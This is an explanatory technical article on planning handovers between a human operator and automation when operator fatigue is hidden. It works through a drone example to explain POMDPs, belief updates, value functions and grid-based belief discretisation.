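# Planning when a human should take over from automation: belief-state POMDPs with a discretised belief about the operator

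## Why is it hard to decide between a person and a machine when the person's state is hidden?

In many automated systems, a person and a machine can both do the same work. A surveillance drone can aim its own camera or leave that to a person on the ground, and a car can steer itself or give the wheel back to the driver. Engineers call this arrangement shared autonomy. A program called the *planner* decides whether the machine or the person, called the *operator*, acts next. This decision is hard when the operator does better than the machine on some occasions and worse on others because of fatigue, overload or distraction that nobody can observe directly. The operator's unobserved condition is called the *operator state*.

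Researchers have worked out this problem in most detail for drone surveillance. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) describes missions that need at least two people per aircraft, one to fly it and one to steer the sensor and interpret its images. In the paper's scenario, automation does most of the flying and a single operator handles the sensor. When an image is poor, the aircraft circles the waypoint again, so every lapse by the operator delays the mission.

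A second setting is video review. In *Optimal Fidelity Selection for Human-Supervised Search*, Gupta and Srivastava (2023) had people watch simulated underwater footage and press a key when they saw a mine. Clips arrived at random and waited in a queue. The reviewer could watch a clip slowly or at three times that speed, and in some versions of the task could pass it to an automatic detector. High workload made reviewers miss more mines at the fast speed, but workload was the only quantity in the system that nobody could observe directly.

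Cars pose the same problem when they ask a driver to take over. Feng and colleagues cite advice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that designers should consider how much time and awareness of the situation a driver needs to resume control safely. According to *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014), a person can take over a semi-autonomous vehicle only when aware of the system's state and not busy with something else. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022) point to an earlier planner for cars that assumed a perfect driver and so treated switching to the human as always safe.

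Measuring the operator helps only partly. Heart rate, pupil diameter and blink rate vary with workload, but Gupta and Srivastava note that they also vary with other things and often need costly equipment to measure. There is also no reliable record of the operator's true state to check the sensors against. In *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings*, Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues (2011) modelled people who each directed a team of unmanned vehicles. They argue that no expert could label the training data correctly, because an outsider cannot tell whether a thinking operator is solving a problem or "wondering about lunch".

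### Handing over by the clock

A fixed rule, such as "hand over to the automation after an hour", can replace an operator who is still performing as well as at the start. Airports in the European Union work under a similar rule, which limits security officers to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray baggage review. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) observe that this limit has no clear empirical basis. In their experiment, *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, screeners worked through a simulated 60-minute session, one group with ten-minute breaks after 20 minutes of screening and one without. The breaks reduced distress, but detection did not decline in either group.

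On other tasks an hour is far too long. Laboratory studies of vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare signals, have often found that people detect fewer of them the longer they work. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* places the typical decline within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the drop in the first 15. Feng and colleagues cite a study in which response rates began to drop after three minutes. An hourly rule would leave such operators in charge for half an hour or more after their performance had fallen.

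There is also no reliable figure for how much vigilance declines with time on task. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) reports that the decline does not always appear and may show more clearly in group averages than in individuals. Evidence from radiology is mixed. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. But *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that readers of screening mammograms mostly improved with time on task. One suggested reason is that a mammogram, unlike a radar signal, stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants.

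Mou and colleagues examined 2,571 crowd workers who had each labelled 200 simple images, and found only 18 whose accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points from the first half of the session to the second. One of the 18 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% somewhere between images 100 and 120 and then recovered completely. No single stopping time suits both workers, and almost any stopping time would have needlessly interrupted the other 2,553.

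Counting tasks instead of minutes is an improvement, but it has a similar weakness. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) criticise systems that apply one threshold throughout a session, because these may send equally hard cases to a fresh expert and an exhausted one. They instead model the expert's accuracy as a function of the number of cases already handled. Feng and colleagues use a simpler model, in which accuracy stays constant up to a fixed number of tasks and then drops by a fixed factor. In both models, the task count determines the expert's fatigue. Costen and colleagues object that it is unrealistic for Feng's model to have everyone tire at the same step, because people differ in how much work they tolerate.

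### An operator who is alert or tired

Costen and colleagues replaced the fixed step with a probabilistic one, in an example simple enough to work by hand. For each photograph a drone takes, the planner chooses between a human operator and an automatic controller. An alert operator takes a good photograph with probability 0.9 and a tired one with probability 0.3. The automation succeeds with probability 0.6, whatever the operator's condition. Nobody measured these values, so the example is not evidence about real drone crews. Costen and colleagues based them on a 2016 journal article by Feng's group. In the 2015 conference version of that work, Feng and colleagues describe their own inputs as "fictional numbers" chosen to fit general trends in research on human performance.

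After each task that an alert operator performs, the operator may tire. Costen and colleagues set the probability at

1 − (1/2)^(1/*n*),

which for *n* = 7 gives 0.094. The chance of staying alert through seven tasks in a row is then 0.906⁷, or one half. They describe *n* as the average number of tasks before tiredness sets in, but it is the median; the mean is 1/0.094, between ten and eleven tasks. The spread is wide. About a quarter of such operators are tired after three tasks, and a quarter are still alert after fourteen. A rule that switched to the automation after the seventh task would therefore dismiss an alert person half the time, and would often have left a tired one at work before that.

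In the original model, a tired operator stays tired, even when doing nothing. Real people recover at least somewhat. Mou and colleagues draw on a study of 117,402 radiology reports written by hospital residents. The quality of the reports tended to fall over the working day and improve around lunch, though less so towards the end of the week. The example therefore adds the assumption that a tired operator who rests while the automation does a task becomes alert again with probability 0.05. This rate, which does not come from a source, gives a tired operator a slightly better than even chance of being alert after resting for fourteen tasks.

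| | Alert operator | Tired operator |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds at a task | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Changes condition after working on a task | 0.094 (tires) | 0 |
| Changes condition after resting for a task | 0 | 0.05 (recovers) |

### The vocabulary of the problem

The standard terms come from the theory of sequential decisions, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) set out in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Each term has a plain meaning in the drone example.

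The *state* is whatever about the present situation bears on what happens next; here it is whether the operator is alert or tired. An *action* is one of the planner's options, which are to give the task to the operator or to give it to the automation. Giving it to the automation is *delegation*. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. A good photograph earns 1 and a bad one 0, so that the expected reward of a task equals its probability of success. (Costen and colleagues count petrol instead, and charge 20 units for each repeated photograph.)

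Rewards also arrive at different times. The *discount factor* is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, a good photograph ten tasks from now counts about 0.60 times as much as one taken now. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this is equivalent to counting all rewards equally but having a 5% chance that the shift ends after each task.

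A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the planner may face. "Use the operator when the operator is alert, and the automation when the operator is tired" is a policy if the planner can see which state the operator is in. In that case, the problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action. For example, an alert operator tires with probability 0.094 after the next task, whether that task is the second of the day or the twentieth.

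If the planner can observe only whether each photograph came out well, and not the operator's condition, the problem becomes a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. The underlying process is the same as before, but the planner has to infer the operator's state from noisy observations. A bad photograph suggests that the operator is tired but doesn't prove it, because an alert operator also spoils one in ten.

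The planner can keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far. With two states a single number is enough, so let *b* be the probability that the operator is tired. Costen and colleagues start the shift at *b* = 0, with an operator known to be alert. Kaelbling and colleagues warn that storing only the more likely state is not sufficient in general. The planner would then record both an operator who is tired with probability 0.55 and one who is tired with probability 0.95 as "tired", although it may well be worth giving the first another task.

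### Choosing for a single task

For one task considered alone, the belief settles the matter. The operator's chance of success is an average over the two conditions:

0.9(1 − *b*) + 0.3*b* = 0.9 − 0.6*b*.

This exceeds the automation's 0.6 exactly when *b* is below 0.5, so the human is the better choice when they are probably not tired. The two tie at 0.5, and above that the automation is better.

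The threshold is a round number only because of the values chosen. In general, it is the difference between the alert operator's and the automation's success probabilities, divided by the difference between the alert and tired operator's. If the automation succeeded with probability 0.8, the threshold would fall to (0.9 − 0.8)/(0.9 − 0.3), or about 0.17. At 0.9 or above, the operator would never be the better choice.

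Mou and colleagues make the same point about human experts generally. Tracking changes in a person's accuracy improves the choice only if that accuracy is sometimes above the machine's and sometimes below it. When they scaled the radiologists' weekly pattern to a realistic range of accuracy, from 0.695 to 0.885, the variation was too small to change the decision about who should read a case, so they had to exaggerate it to get a useful test. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 is also large, and it makes the operator's hidden state matter more than it would in many workplaces.

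### Why the single-task answer is not enough

Each assignment can change the operator's state, so Zhang and colleagues treat the choice as a sequence rather than as separate decisions. In the drone example, an alert operator who is given a task has a 0.094 chance of becoming tired, and a tired operator has a 0.05 chance of recovering when the automation is given the task. Applying the 0.5 threshold afresh at every task ignores both effects, because the comparison between 0.9 − 0.6*b* and 0.6 includes neither probability.

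Assignments also differ in what they reveal about the operator. A tired operator fails with probability 0.7 and an alert one with probability 0.1, so a tired operator is seven times as likely to fail, and an alert one is three times as likely to succeed. Having the automation take the photograph reveals nothing about the operator. Mou and colleagues' system has the same limitation, because it can check the expert's accuracy only on the cases it has sent to the expert.

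Two tasks are enough to show the effect. Suppose *b* is 0.55 and both tasks count equally. The single-task rule picks the automation for the first task because the operator's chance of success is only 0.57. After the operator rests during that task, *b* is still 0.52, so the rule picks the automation again. The expected number of good photographs from the two tasks is 1.2.

Suppose instead that the operator takes the first task. If the photograph is good, *b* falls to about 0.36, even allowing for the risk that the work was tiring, and the operator is the better choice for the second task, with a success probability of 0.69. If the photograph is bad, *b* rises to about 0.91 and the automation takes over at 0.6. The second task is then worth 0.57 × 0.69 + 0.43 × 0.6, or about 0.65, and the total is 1.22. Choosing the operator first loses 0.03 on the first task but gains about 0.05 on the second.

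Giving the operator a task partly to learn the operator's condition is called *probing*. Kaelbling and colleagues do not treat probing as a separate kind of action, since in general every action both changes the world and yields information, and a planner has to weigh both effects along with the immediate reward. This is harder over a longer shift. What the planner learns from a probe can improve many later choices, which is a reason to choose the operator when *b* is near 0.5. But a rested operator can also be useful for many later tasks, which is a reason to choose the automation.

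## How does a hidden operator state become a belief MDP?

Comparing the options by hand is practical for two tasks but not for a whole shift. Standard methods for solving longer MDPs calculate the value of each state from the values of the states that may follow it. These methods require a state that the planner can observe, but the operator's condition is hidden. However, the planner always has access to its own belief. Using that belief as the state turns the problem back into an MDP, called the *belief MDP*.

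The starting point is a full specification of the POMDP. Kaelbling and colleagues list six components, to which the table adds the discount factor.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | The states | Alert, tired |
| *A* | The actions | Operator, automation |
| *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) | Probability of moving from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a* | 0.094 for tiring after work, 0.05 for recovering after rest |
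| *R*(*s*, *a*) | Expected reward of action *a* in state *s* | 0.9 or 0.3 for the operator, 0.6 for the automation |
| Ω | The possible observations | Good photograph, bad photograph |
| *O* | Probability of each observation | A bad photograph has probability 0.1 from an alert operator, 0.7 from a tired one |
| *γ* | The discount factor | 0.95 |

The observations and their probabilities are what a POMDP adds to an ordinary MDP. The planner also needs a belief to start from.

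### Updating the belief after a photograph

Suppose the operator is tired with probability 0.4 and the planner gives them the next task. Before the photograph arrives, the planner can work out how likely it is to be bad:

0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.06 + 0.28 = 0.34.

A tired operator accounts for 0.28 of this 0.34. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the operator is tired given a bad photograph is 0.28/0.34, or 0.824. A good photograph has probability 0.66, of which a tired operator accounts for 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The probability that the operator is tired given a good photograph is then 0.12/0.66, or 0.182.

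The work itself may also have tired the operator. Someone who was alert during the task is tired afterwards with probability 0.094, which raises the two results slightly:

- after a bad photograph, 0.824 + 0.094 × 0.176 = 0.840;
- after a good photograph, 0.182 + 0.094 × 0.818 = 0.259.

Kara and Yüksel (2024), in *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control*, distinguish the *filter*, which is the probability of a state given the observations up to and including that time, from the *predictor*, which is the probability of the state one step after the latest observation. Here the filter is 0.824 and the predictor is 0.840. The planner needs the predictor because it is choosing who does the next task.

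In symbols, the new belief after action *a* and observation *o* is

*b*′(*s*′) = Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*),

where the sum runs over the possible present states and *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) = Σ*ₛ* *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) is the probability of the observation, such as the 0.34 above.

The two new beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.34 × 0.840 + 0.66 × 0.259, or about 0.457. The planner would get the same number without the photograph, by adding the risk of tiring to the original 0.4. So on average, a photograph leaves the planner's belief that the operator is tired at 0.457. A probe is useful because its result moves the belief above or below that average.

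### Two conventions about timing

The drone example assumes that a photograph reflects the operator's condition while taking it. Kaelbling and colleagues use the other common convention, in which the observation depends on the state *after* the transition. That suits a robot that moves and then looks around. The update then runs in the opposite order, with the transition first and Bayes' rule second:

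*b*′(*s*′) = *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) Σ*ₛ* *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) *b*(*s*) / *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*).

With the same numbers, the belief would first rise from 0.4 to 0.457, then go to 0.855 after a bad photograph or 0.219 after a good one. The probability of a bad photograph would be 0.374 instead of 0.34. Kaelbling and colleagues note that either kind of model can represent the same problems, though converting to theirs may require more states. In the drone example, each state could record the operator's condition both during the last task and after it, which would make four states instead of two.

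The choice is easy to get wrong when one program estimates the probabilities and another plans with them. Gupta and Srivastava assume that workload stays constant while a person watches a 5-to-15-second clip, and they fit the probability of each observation given the workload during that clip. Their planner's update applies these probabilities to the workload after the transition. Unless the fitted transition is the one that leads into the clip, the update applies evidence about workload during one clip to workload at the start of the next.

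### When the automation does the task

The automation's photographs give no information about the operator, so the belief changes only because the operator may recover. A tired operator stays tired with probability 0.95, so *b*, the probability that the operator is tired, becomes 0.95*b*. For example, a belief of 0.4 becomes 0.38.

This change is deterministic, so the planner can compute the effect of a run of delegated tasks in advance. If a bad photograph has just raised the belief *b* to 0.840, the automation has to do eleven tasks in a row before *b* drops below 0.5.

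The planner's choices depend heavily on the assumed recovery rate. In the original model of Costen and colleagues, rest changes nothing, so the belief would stay the same while the automation worked. A fixed policy would then give the same choice at every task, and an operator once relieved would never get another task unless something else in the situation changed. Gupta and Srivastava also assume that delegation leaves workload unchanged, but in their system delegating removes a clip from the queue, and a shorter queue can be a reason to return to the human reviewer.

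### Why the belief can replace the history

A planner can choose just as well using its belief about the operator's state as it can using the full sequence of good and bad results from the operator's photographs. Using the full sequence would soon give it too many cases to consider, because the number of possible sequences doubles with each photograph and reaches 1,024 after ten.

Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits this result to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Hauskrecht gives two requirements for a summary of the history to be *sufficient*. It must give the same probabilities as the full history for the present state, and for the next observation after any action. The belief meets the first requirement by definition. It meets the second because, in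 the model, the next photograph depends only on who takes it and on the operator's present condition. Once the planner has the probability of each condition, earlier photographs add no information about the next photograph.

Simpler summaries can fail this test. Suppose the planner kept only a count of good and bad photographs. Starting from a belief of 0.4, a bad photograph followed by a good one leads to a belief of 0.67, whereas a good one followed by a bad one leads to 0.74. The later photograph affects the belief more because the operator may have tired since the earlier one. A planner that used only the count would treat both cases the same.

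Mahajan, in the *Introduction* to partially observed problems in a set of course notes, reaches the result by calculating a value for every possible history and for every belief, then showing that each history has the same value as the belief it produces. The belief also does not depend on the policy that chose the past actions, provided the planner remembers those actions. Two planners with different policies would hold the same belief if they had made the same assignments and seen the same photographs.

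The argument can fail when observations are delayed, as Hauskrecht notes. If someone graded each photograph two tasks late, a belief about the operator's present condition would not be enough to predict the next grade, which would depend on the operator's condition two tasks earlier. The hidden states also have to capture everything relevant about the operator. If operators tired faster after an hour of work than after a rest, the model would need more than one alert state.

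### Transitions, rewards and the Bellman equation

The belief MDP has beliefs as its states and keeps the actions of the original problem. The probability of moving from one belief to another is the total probability of the observations that lead to the new belief. For example, from *b* = 0.4, giving the task to the operator changes the belief to 0.840 with probability 0.34 and to 0.259 with probability 0.66. Giving the task to the automation changes it to 0.38 with certainty.

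The expected reward is an average over the hidden states:

*ρ*(*b*, *a*) = Σ*ₛ* *b*(*s*) *R*(*s*, *a*).

For the operator this average is 0.9 − 0.6*b*, as in the single-task comparison, and for the automation it is 0.6. Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the definition may look strange, since the planner seems to earn a reward merely for believing that the operator is alert. But if the model is correct, the operator is tired in 40% of the cases where the planner's belief is 0.4, so the average is the true expected reward.

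The *value function* *V*(*b*) is the expected total discounted reward from belief *b* onwards when the planner always chooses the best action. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

*V*(*b*) = maxₐ [ *ρ*(*b*, *a*) + *γ* Σₒ *P*(*o* | *b*, *a*) *V*(*b*′) ],

where *b*′ is the updated belief after observation *o*. In the drone example, *V*(*b*) is the larger of two quantities:

- operator: 0.9 − 0.6*b* + 0.95 × [ (0.9 − 0.6*b*) *V*(*b*_good) + (0.1 + 0.6*b*) *V*(*b*_bad) ];
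- automation: 0.6 + 0.95 × *V*(0.95*b*).

The 0.95 in front of each value is the discount factor, while the 0.95 inside the last bracket is the chance that a tired operator is still tired after a rest. They are equal only by coincidence. The comparison now includes both effects that the single-task rule ignores. The next beliefs account for the risk of tiring and the chance of recovery. The information from a probe also counts, because the operator's side of the comparison has two possible next beliefs and the planner can act differently after each.

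The unknown *V* appears on both sides of the equation, so *value iteration* starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeats. The discount factor *γ* makes the remaining error shrink in every round. Hauskrecht gives a bound for deciding when to stop. If the last round changed no value by more than *ε*, the result is within *γε*/(1 − *γ*) of the true value function. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 19*ε*, so a last change of 0.001 guarantees values accurate to 0.019.

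### When part of the state is visible

In the drone example, the operator's condition is the whole state. Most systems also have a state that the planner can observe, such as the number of clips in a queue or the next waypoint on a route. In *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability*, Ong, Png and colleagues split the state into a visible part *x* and a hidden part *y*, and keep a belief over *y* alone. The planner's state is then the actual value of *x* paired with a belief about *y*.

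Gupta and Srivastava's planner has this form. It observes the queue length directly and keeps one number, the probability that the reviewer's workload is high. If the queue could hold up to 20 clips, there would be 42 combinations of the 21 queue lengths and two workload levels, and a planner that treated the queue length as hidden would have to keep a probability for each.

Ong and colleagues illustrate the saving with two variables, *x* and *y*, that can each take two values. The possible beliefs about them fill a tetrahedron, with one of the four combinations of values at each corner. If the planner can see *x*, every belief lies on one of two opposite edges, one for each value of *x*. The saving is larger in their example of an underwater vehicle with 100 possible horizontal positions, five depths and 25 orientations. Without visible components, the space of beliefs has 12,500 dimensions.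 An accurate pressure sensor and a gyroscope reduce it to 125 separate spaces of 100 dimensions each.

The value function for such a system has a separate function of the belief for each visible state, so the best action can depend on the visible state even when the belief is the same. Gupta and Srivastava's reward includes a penalty for every waiting clip, so assigning the next clip to a reviewer whose workload is probably high may be the right choice when the queue is short but not when it is long.

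The visible part can also be evidence about the hidden part. In Gupta and Srivastava's model it is not, because new clips arrive at random and the time a clip takes depends only on its playback speed. If overloaded reviewers worked more slowly, a growing queue would be a sign of high workload. Ong and colleagues allow for this by letting the probability of the next *x* depend on *y*, so the planner must include the change in *x* in its Bayesian update.

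The hidden part can be the operator's goal as well as a condition like fatigue. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015), a person steers a robot towards a goal that the robot does not know. The planner observes the robot's position and keeps a belief only about the goal, which it infers from the person's steering.

Designers sometimes treat a quantity as visible even though its sensor is slightly noisy. Ong and colleagues consider this reasonable when the remaining uncertainty hardly affects the decision, but they show that it produces an optimistic value function, which is an upper bound on what the planner can achieve.

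### Why the value function is convex

With two hidden states, the value function can be plotted as the expected number of good photographs against *b*, which runs from 0 for a surely alert operator to 1 for a surely tired one. When one task remains, the operator's expected number falls in a straight line from 0.9 to 0.3 as *b* increases, while the automation's stays at 0.6. The value function is the higher of these two lines at each *b*, so it follows the operator's line up to *b* = 0.5 and the automation's line after that.

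This function is *piecewise linear*, because it consists of straight segments. It is also *convex*, meaning a straight line between any two points on it never passes below it. Taking the highest of a set of straight lines at each point always produces this shape.

When two tasks remain, the planner has six possible plans. Either the operator or the automation takes the first photograph. If the operator takes it, the choice for the second task can depend on the result. The table gives each plan's expected number of good photographs, without discounting.

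| First task | Second task | If alert at the start | If tired at the start | Best when *b* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Operator | 1.74 | 0.60 | below 0.10 |
| Operator | Operator after a good photograph, automation after a bad one | 1.72 | 0.81 | between 0.10 and 0.57 |
| Operator | Automation after a good photograph, operator after a bad one | 1.52 | 0.69 | never |
| Operator | Automation | 1.50 | 0.90 | never |
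| Automation | Operator | 1.50 | 0.93 | never |
| Automation | Automation | 1.20 | 1.20 | above 0.57 |

A plan's value at any belief is the average of its alert and tired values, weighted by the probability of each condition. So each plan's value is again a straight line, and the value function at each belief is the highest of the six lines. It has a steep segment on the left, a slightly less steep one in the middle, which comes from the probing plan, and a level one on the right.

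It may seem surprising that the lines stay straight. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation, which itself depends on *b*, so the next belief is a curved function of the present one. After a bad photograph it is

[0.7*b* + 0.094 × 0.1(1 − *b*)] / (0.1 + 0.6*b*).

But the Bellman equation multiplies the value of each next belief by the probability of reaching it, here 0.1 + 0.6*b*, which cancels the denominator. *Optimal Control of Partiality Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Arabneydi, 2012) shows this cancellation step by step. So if the value function is piecewise linear and convex with one task left, it is also piecewise linear and convex with two left, then three, and so on. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) proves this for any finite number of remaining steps.

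The number of plans grows quickly, to 42 with three tasks left and 1,806 with four, but most are never the best. If the shift has no fixed end, the value function is the limit of the value functions for finite numbers of tasks. It is still convex, but Hauskrecht points out that it need not consist of finitely many straight segments.

Convexity means that free information never lowers the planner's expected value. Take *b* = 0.5 with two tasks left, where the best plan is worth 1.26 good photographs. If a perfect test first revealed the operator's condition, the planner could expect 1.74 half the time and 1.20 the other half, or 1.47 on average. The planner should therefore give up no more than 0.21 photographs for the test. An imperfect test is worth less, but its value cannot be negative, because the planner can ignore the result.

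Kaelbling and colleagues explain the value curve's shape by saying that a planner in the middle of the belief space cannot match its actions to the true state very well, so it tends to get less reward. In the drone example, though, the value is lowest at the end where the planner is sure the operator is tired, because an operator who may be alert can still be useful. The value lost to uncertainty is the gap between the curve and the straight line joining its two ends.

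If the planner minimises costs, as Costen and colleagues do with petrol, the value function is concave instead of convex. The shape also depends on attaching rewards to the operator's actual condition rather than to the belief. Xuan and Wang (2025), in *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives*, plan for a drone that must become confident of a target's location. Their objective is a threshold on the belief itself, so convexity no longer holds. Requiring at least 90% confidence that a driver is alert before handing over the wheel would be the same kind of objective.

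### An exact conversion with infinitely many states

The conversion is exact. Kaelbling and colleagues state that the best policy for the belief MDP, together with a correct belief update, is also the best for the original POMDP. However, the belief MDP has a much larger state space. The operator has only two conditions, but *b* can be any number from 0 to 1, and the Bellman equation has to hold at every value of *b*.

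Xuan and Wang observe that only finitely many beliefs can follow directly from any given one. In the drone example there are three, two if the operator works and one if the automation does. But starting from *b* = 0.4, ten tasks can unfold in 59,049 ways, and different sequences generally lead to different beliefs. A table with one row per state, which is enough for a small MDP, therefore cannot hold the value function. Some solvers use the function's convexity to store it as a set of straight lines, while Gupta and Srivastava allow the belief only eleven values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

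## How is the belief put on a grid, and what does rounding do to it?

Gupta and Srivastava's eleven values form a *grid*, a finite set of beliefs that stands in for all the others. The distance between neighbouring points, here 0.1, is the *grid step*. Lovejoy's *Computationally Feasible Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (1991) used a grid of this kind to compute policies and to bound how much value they lose. Updated beliefs usually fall between grid points, so the planner needs a rule for putting them back on the grid. With the simplest rule, the planner in the drone example can keep a fully recovered operator off work for the rest of the shift.

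### From a grid to a finite MDP

A grid planner works in four steps:

1. Choose the grid points. In the drone example these are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
2. From every grid point, compute the exact updated belief for each action and each observation. The operator's task has two possible results and the automation's has one, so eleven points give 33 updates.
3. Map every updated belief back to the grid.
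4. Run value iteration on the resulting table of grid points, rewards and transition probabilities.

Two rules are common for the third step. *Nearest-point rounding* replaces the updated belief with the closest grid point. *Interpolation* splits it between the surrounding grid points, with weights chosen so that the weighted average of those points equals the updated belief.

If the belief is at the grid point 0.4 and the operator gets the next task, the exact belief becomes 0.840 after a bad photograph, which has probability 0.34, and 0.259 after a good one. Rounding moves these to 0.8 and 0.3. Interpolation instead splits 0.840 between 0.8 and 0.9, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and splits 0.259 between 0.2 and 0.3 by the same rule. Multiplying the weights by the probabilities of the two photographs gives the transition probabilities of the finite MDP.

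| Next grid point, from 0.4 | Probability with rounding | Probability with interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.39 |
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.14 |

In symbols, the probability of moving from grid point *g* to grid point *g*′ under action *a* is

*P*(*g*′ | *g*, *a*) = Σₒ *P*(*o* | *g*, *a*) *λ*(*g*′, *b*′),

where *b*′ is the exact belief after observation *o* and *λ*(*g*′, *b*′) is the weight that the mapping rule gives to *g*′. The weights for each *b*′ lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the results are genuine probabilities. Hauskrecht proves that if the weights are fixed in advance, the planner can find the values at the grid points by solving an ordinary MDP with one state per point and the same discount factor. Value iteration on that MDP always converges. This is an advantage over fitting a smooth curve to the grid values by least squares,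 which can make value iteration diverge.

The first rounds are easy to check by hand. Starting from zero, one round gives each grid point the value of its better single task, which is 0.72 at 0.3, 0.66 at 0.4 and 0.6 at 0.8. In the second round, the operator's side of the comparison at 0.4 is, with rounding,

0.66 + 0.95 × (0.66 × 0.72 + 0.34 × 0.6) = 1.305.

Choosing the automation is worth 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.66 = 1.227. Interpolation gives 1.321 for the operator, so the operator is the better choice. The interpolated value is exact at this stage because the one-task value function is linear between neighbouring grid points.

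### How many points a grid needs

A uniform grid with step 1/*M* contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/*M*. Its size is the number of ways to share *M* equal units of probability among *n* hidden states:

C(*M* + *n* − 1, *n* − 1) = (*M* + *n* − 1)! / [*M*! (*n* − 1)!].

With a step of 0.1, so that *M* = 10, the grid grows as follows.

| Hidden states | Grid points |
|---|---|
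| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |

Two or three operator states therefore cause no difficulty. The number of grid points rises quickly when a model combines several hidden traits, because each combination of levels is a separate state. Three levels of fatigue and three of workload make nine states, which need 43,758 grid points. Visible quantities add far fewer points because they only multiply the size of the grid. A planner with two workload levels and 21 possible queue lengths needs 11 belief points for each queue length, or 231 in total.

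Making the step smaller also adds many more grid points when there are many hidden states. For 20 states, Hauskrecht reports that a step of 0.5 takes 210 points and a step of 0.2 takes 42,504. In *Feature-Based Belief Aggregation for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Li, Hammar and Bertsekas (2025) studied a search problem in which each site may or may not hold a treasure. With four sites there are 17 hidden states, and a full grid with step 0.1 has 5.3 million points. With five sites there are 33 states and about 1.5 billion points. On the full belief space, their computation did not finish within two hours for any problem with more than four sites, so they grouped hidden states before building the grid.

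In *An ε-Optimal Grid-Based Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Bonet describes a grid method that guarantees a solution within any chosen error *ε* of the optimum. The computation it needs grows manageably as *ε* shrinks, but still grows exponentially with the number of hidden states.

### Rounding to the nearest point

With two hidden states, nearest-point rounding means rounding one number. With more states, rounding each probability separately can produce numbers that do not add up to 1. Suppose an operator is alert with probability 0.26, tired with probability 0.37 and distracted with probability 0.37. Rounded to tenths, these become 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4, which total 1.1.

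*Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (Saldi, Yüksel and Linder, 2017) adjusts the rounded probabilities until they sum to 1. If the sum is too high, it subtracts one grid step from the probability that rounding raised most. If the sum is too low, it adds one step to the probability that rounding lowered most. Here rounding raised the first probability by 0.04 and the others by 0.03, so the procedure lowers the first to 0.2, giving 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

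The largest error in any one probability is (1/*M*)(1 − 1/*n*), where 1/*M* is the grid step and *n* is the number of states. With a step of 0.1, this is 0.05 for two states and 0.09 for ten, so a grid with the same step is less accurate when there are more states.

Saldi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the performance of the computed policies approaches the best possible as the grid gets finer. Their proof doesn't establish how good any particular grid is, and rounding beliefs to a coarse grid can produce a policy that performs badly.

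### The frozen belief

Suppose the operator is tired with probability 0.8 and rests while the automation works. Each rest multiplies the belief by 0.95, so the exact belief falls to 0.76, then 0.722, and drops below 0.5 at the tenth step. If the planner recalls the operator when the automation is no longer more likely than the operator to succeed at a single task, the operator gets the eleventh task.

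Now suppose the planner rounds its belief to the nearest tenth after every task. The first rest lowers the belief from 0.8 to 0.76, which rounds back to 0.8. Every later rest repeats this update, so the belief stays at 0.8 and the planner never recalls the operator. After 50 rests, the true probability of tiredness is about 0.06, and the operator would succeed with probability 0.86. The planner's belief is still 0.8, so it keeps choosing the automation, which succeeds with probability 0.6.

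Halving the step to 0.05 produces a different error, in which the belief falls too quickly. A belief of 0.76 rounds to 0.75, and each further rest lowers it by a whole step, although the exact change is smaller. After six rests the belief reaches 0.5, while the exact value is 0.588.

| Rests so far | Exact belief | Step 0.1 | Step 0.05 | Step 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
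| 1 | 0.760 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.722 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
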